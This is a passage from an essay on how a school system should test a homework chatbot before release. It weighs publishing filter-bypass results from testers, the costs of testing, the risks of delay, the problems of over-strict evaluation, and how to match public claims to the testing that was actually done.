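A published success rate could still encourage some people to try to bypass the filters. If testers needed only ten minutes to bypass them, the agency should repair the weakness and test again before publishing that number. But it should set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, so that an unfinished repair doesn't keep the result secret indefinitely. In the meantime, it can restrict access, which protects pupils better than withholding the result.

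Publication also puts useful pressure on the agency, because if it has to report that its chatbot failed the test with curious pupils, it has to explain why it is offering the chatbot to Year 7.

### How much testing is enough

Cost is a weak reason for a state department to skip full testing, though critics can reasonably ask whether a homework assistant needs it. The tests before launch in the table, together with the self-harm disclosures, would take about 290 hours of reading, labelling and attacking, or about $17,400 at $60 an hour. Even if prizes, grading and management doubled the bill, it would come to about 70 cents per pupil in a system with 50,000 pupils. A single school with 500 pupils would pay about $70 per pupil for the same work, which is a good reason to test once for everyone.

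The delay caused by testing is a more serious objection. Suppose that without a school chatbot, 30 pupils a month get a seriously harmful answer from public chatbots. A sound school chatbot would reduce this to 10, so 60 more pupils would get such an answer during three months of testing. But an untested chatbot could have a hidden fault that raises the number to 300 a month. Releasing it at once would be better on average only if the chance of such a fault were below about 7%, because at that chance the expected number is about 30 a month, the same as without a school chatbot.

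The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. People who favour an early release tend to think that a serious fault is unlikely, that somebody would notice it quickly, and that pupils would use the school chatbot instead of a public one. The benefit is smaller if pupils would use both, and an early release could do harm for months if most faults are misses that nobody notices. A supervised release to a few classes is often a good compromise because it gives some pupils the benefit early and limits the number affected by a fault.

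Testing can also be too strict. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A department that rejected every chatbot that failed once would leave its pupils with public chatbots, and its staff would soon see the tests as an obstacle. OMB likewise tells agencies to keep their risk practices proportionate to the expected risk.

An agency can test less when a failure would do little harm, but its claims should still match the testing it did. A town council that launches a chatbot for bin collections might reasonably spend one afternoon checking common questions and trying a few obvious tricks, since little harm follows if someone gets it to write a rude poem. The council can then say that the chatbot usually gives the right collection day and that people may be able to make it misbehave. If it wants to tell residents that its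 safeguards are robust, it needs to pay skilled people to attack them.

The same rule gives a school system some freedom. A department that can't afford professional testers this year could offer the chatbot only in lessons with a teacher present, and tell parents that it has tested the chatbot in ordinary use but not against determined attempts to misuse it. That would be an honest basis for a limited release. The department would need evidence about unsupervised use before letting every pupil use the chatbot at midnight.
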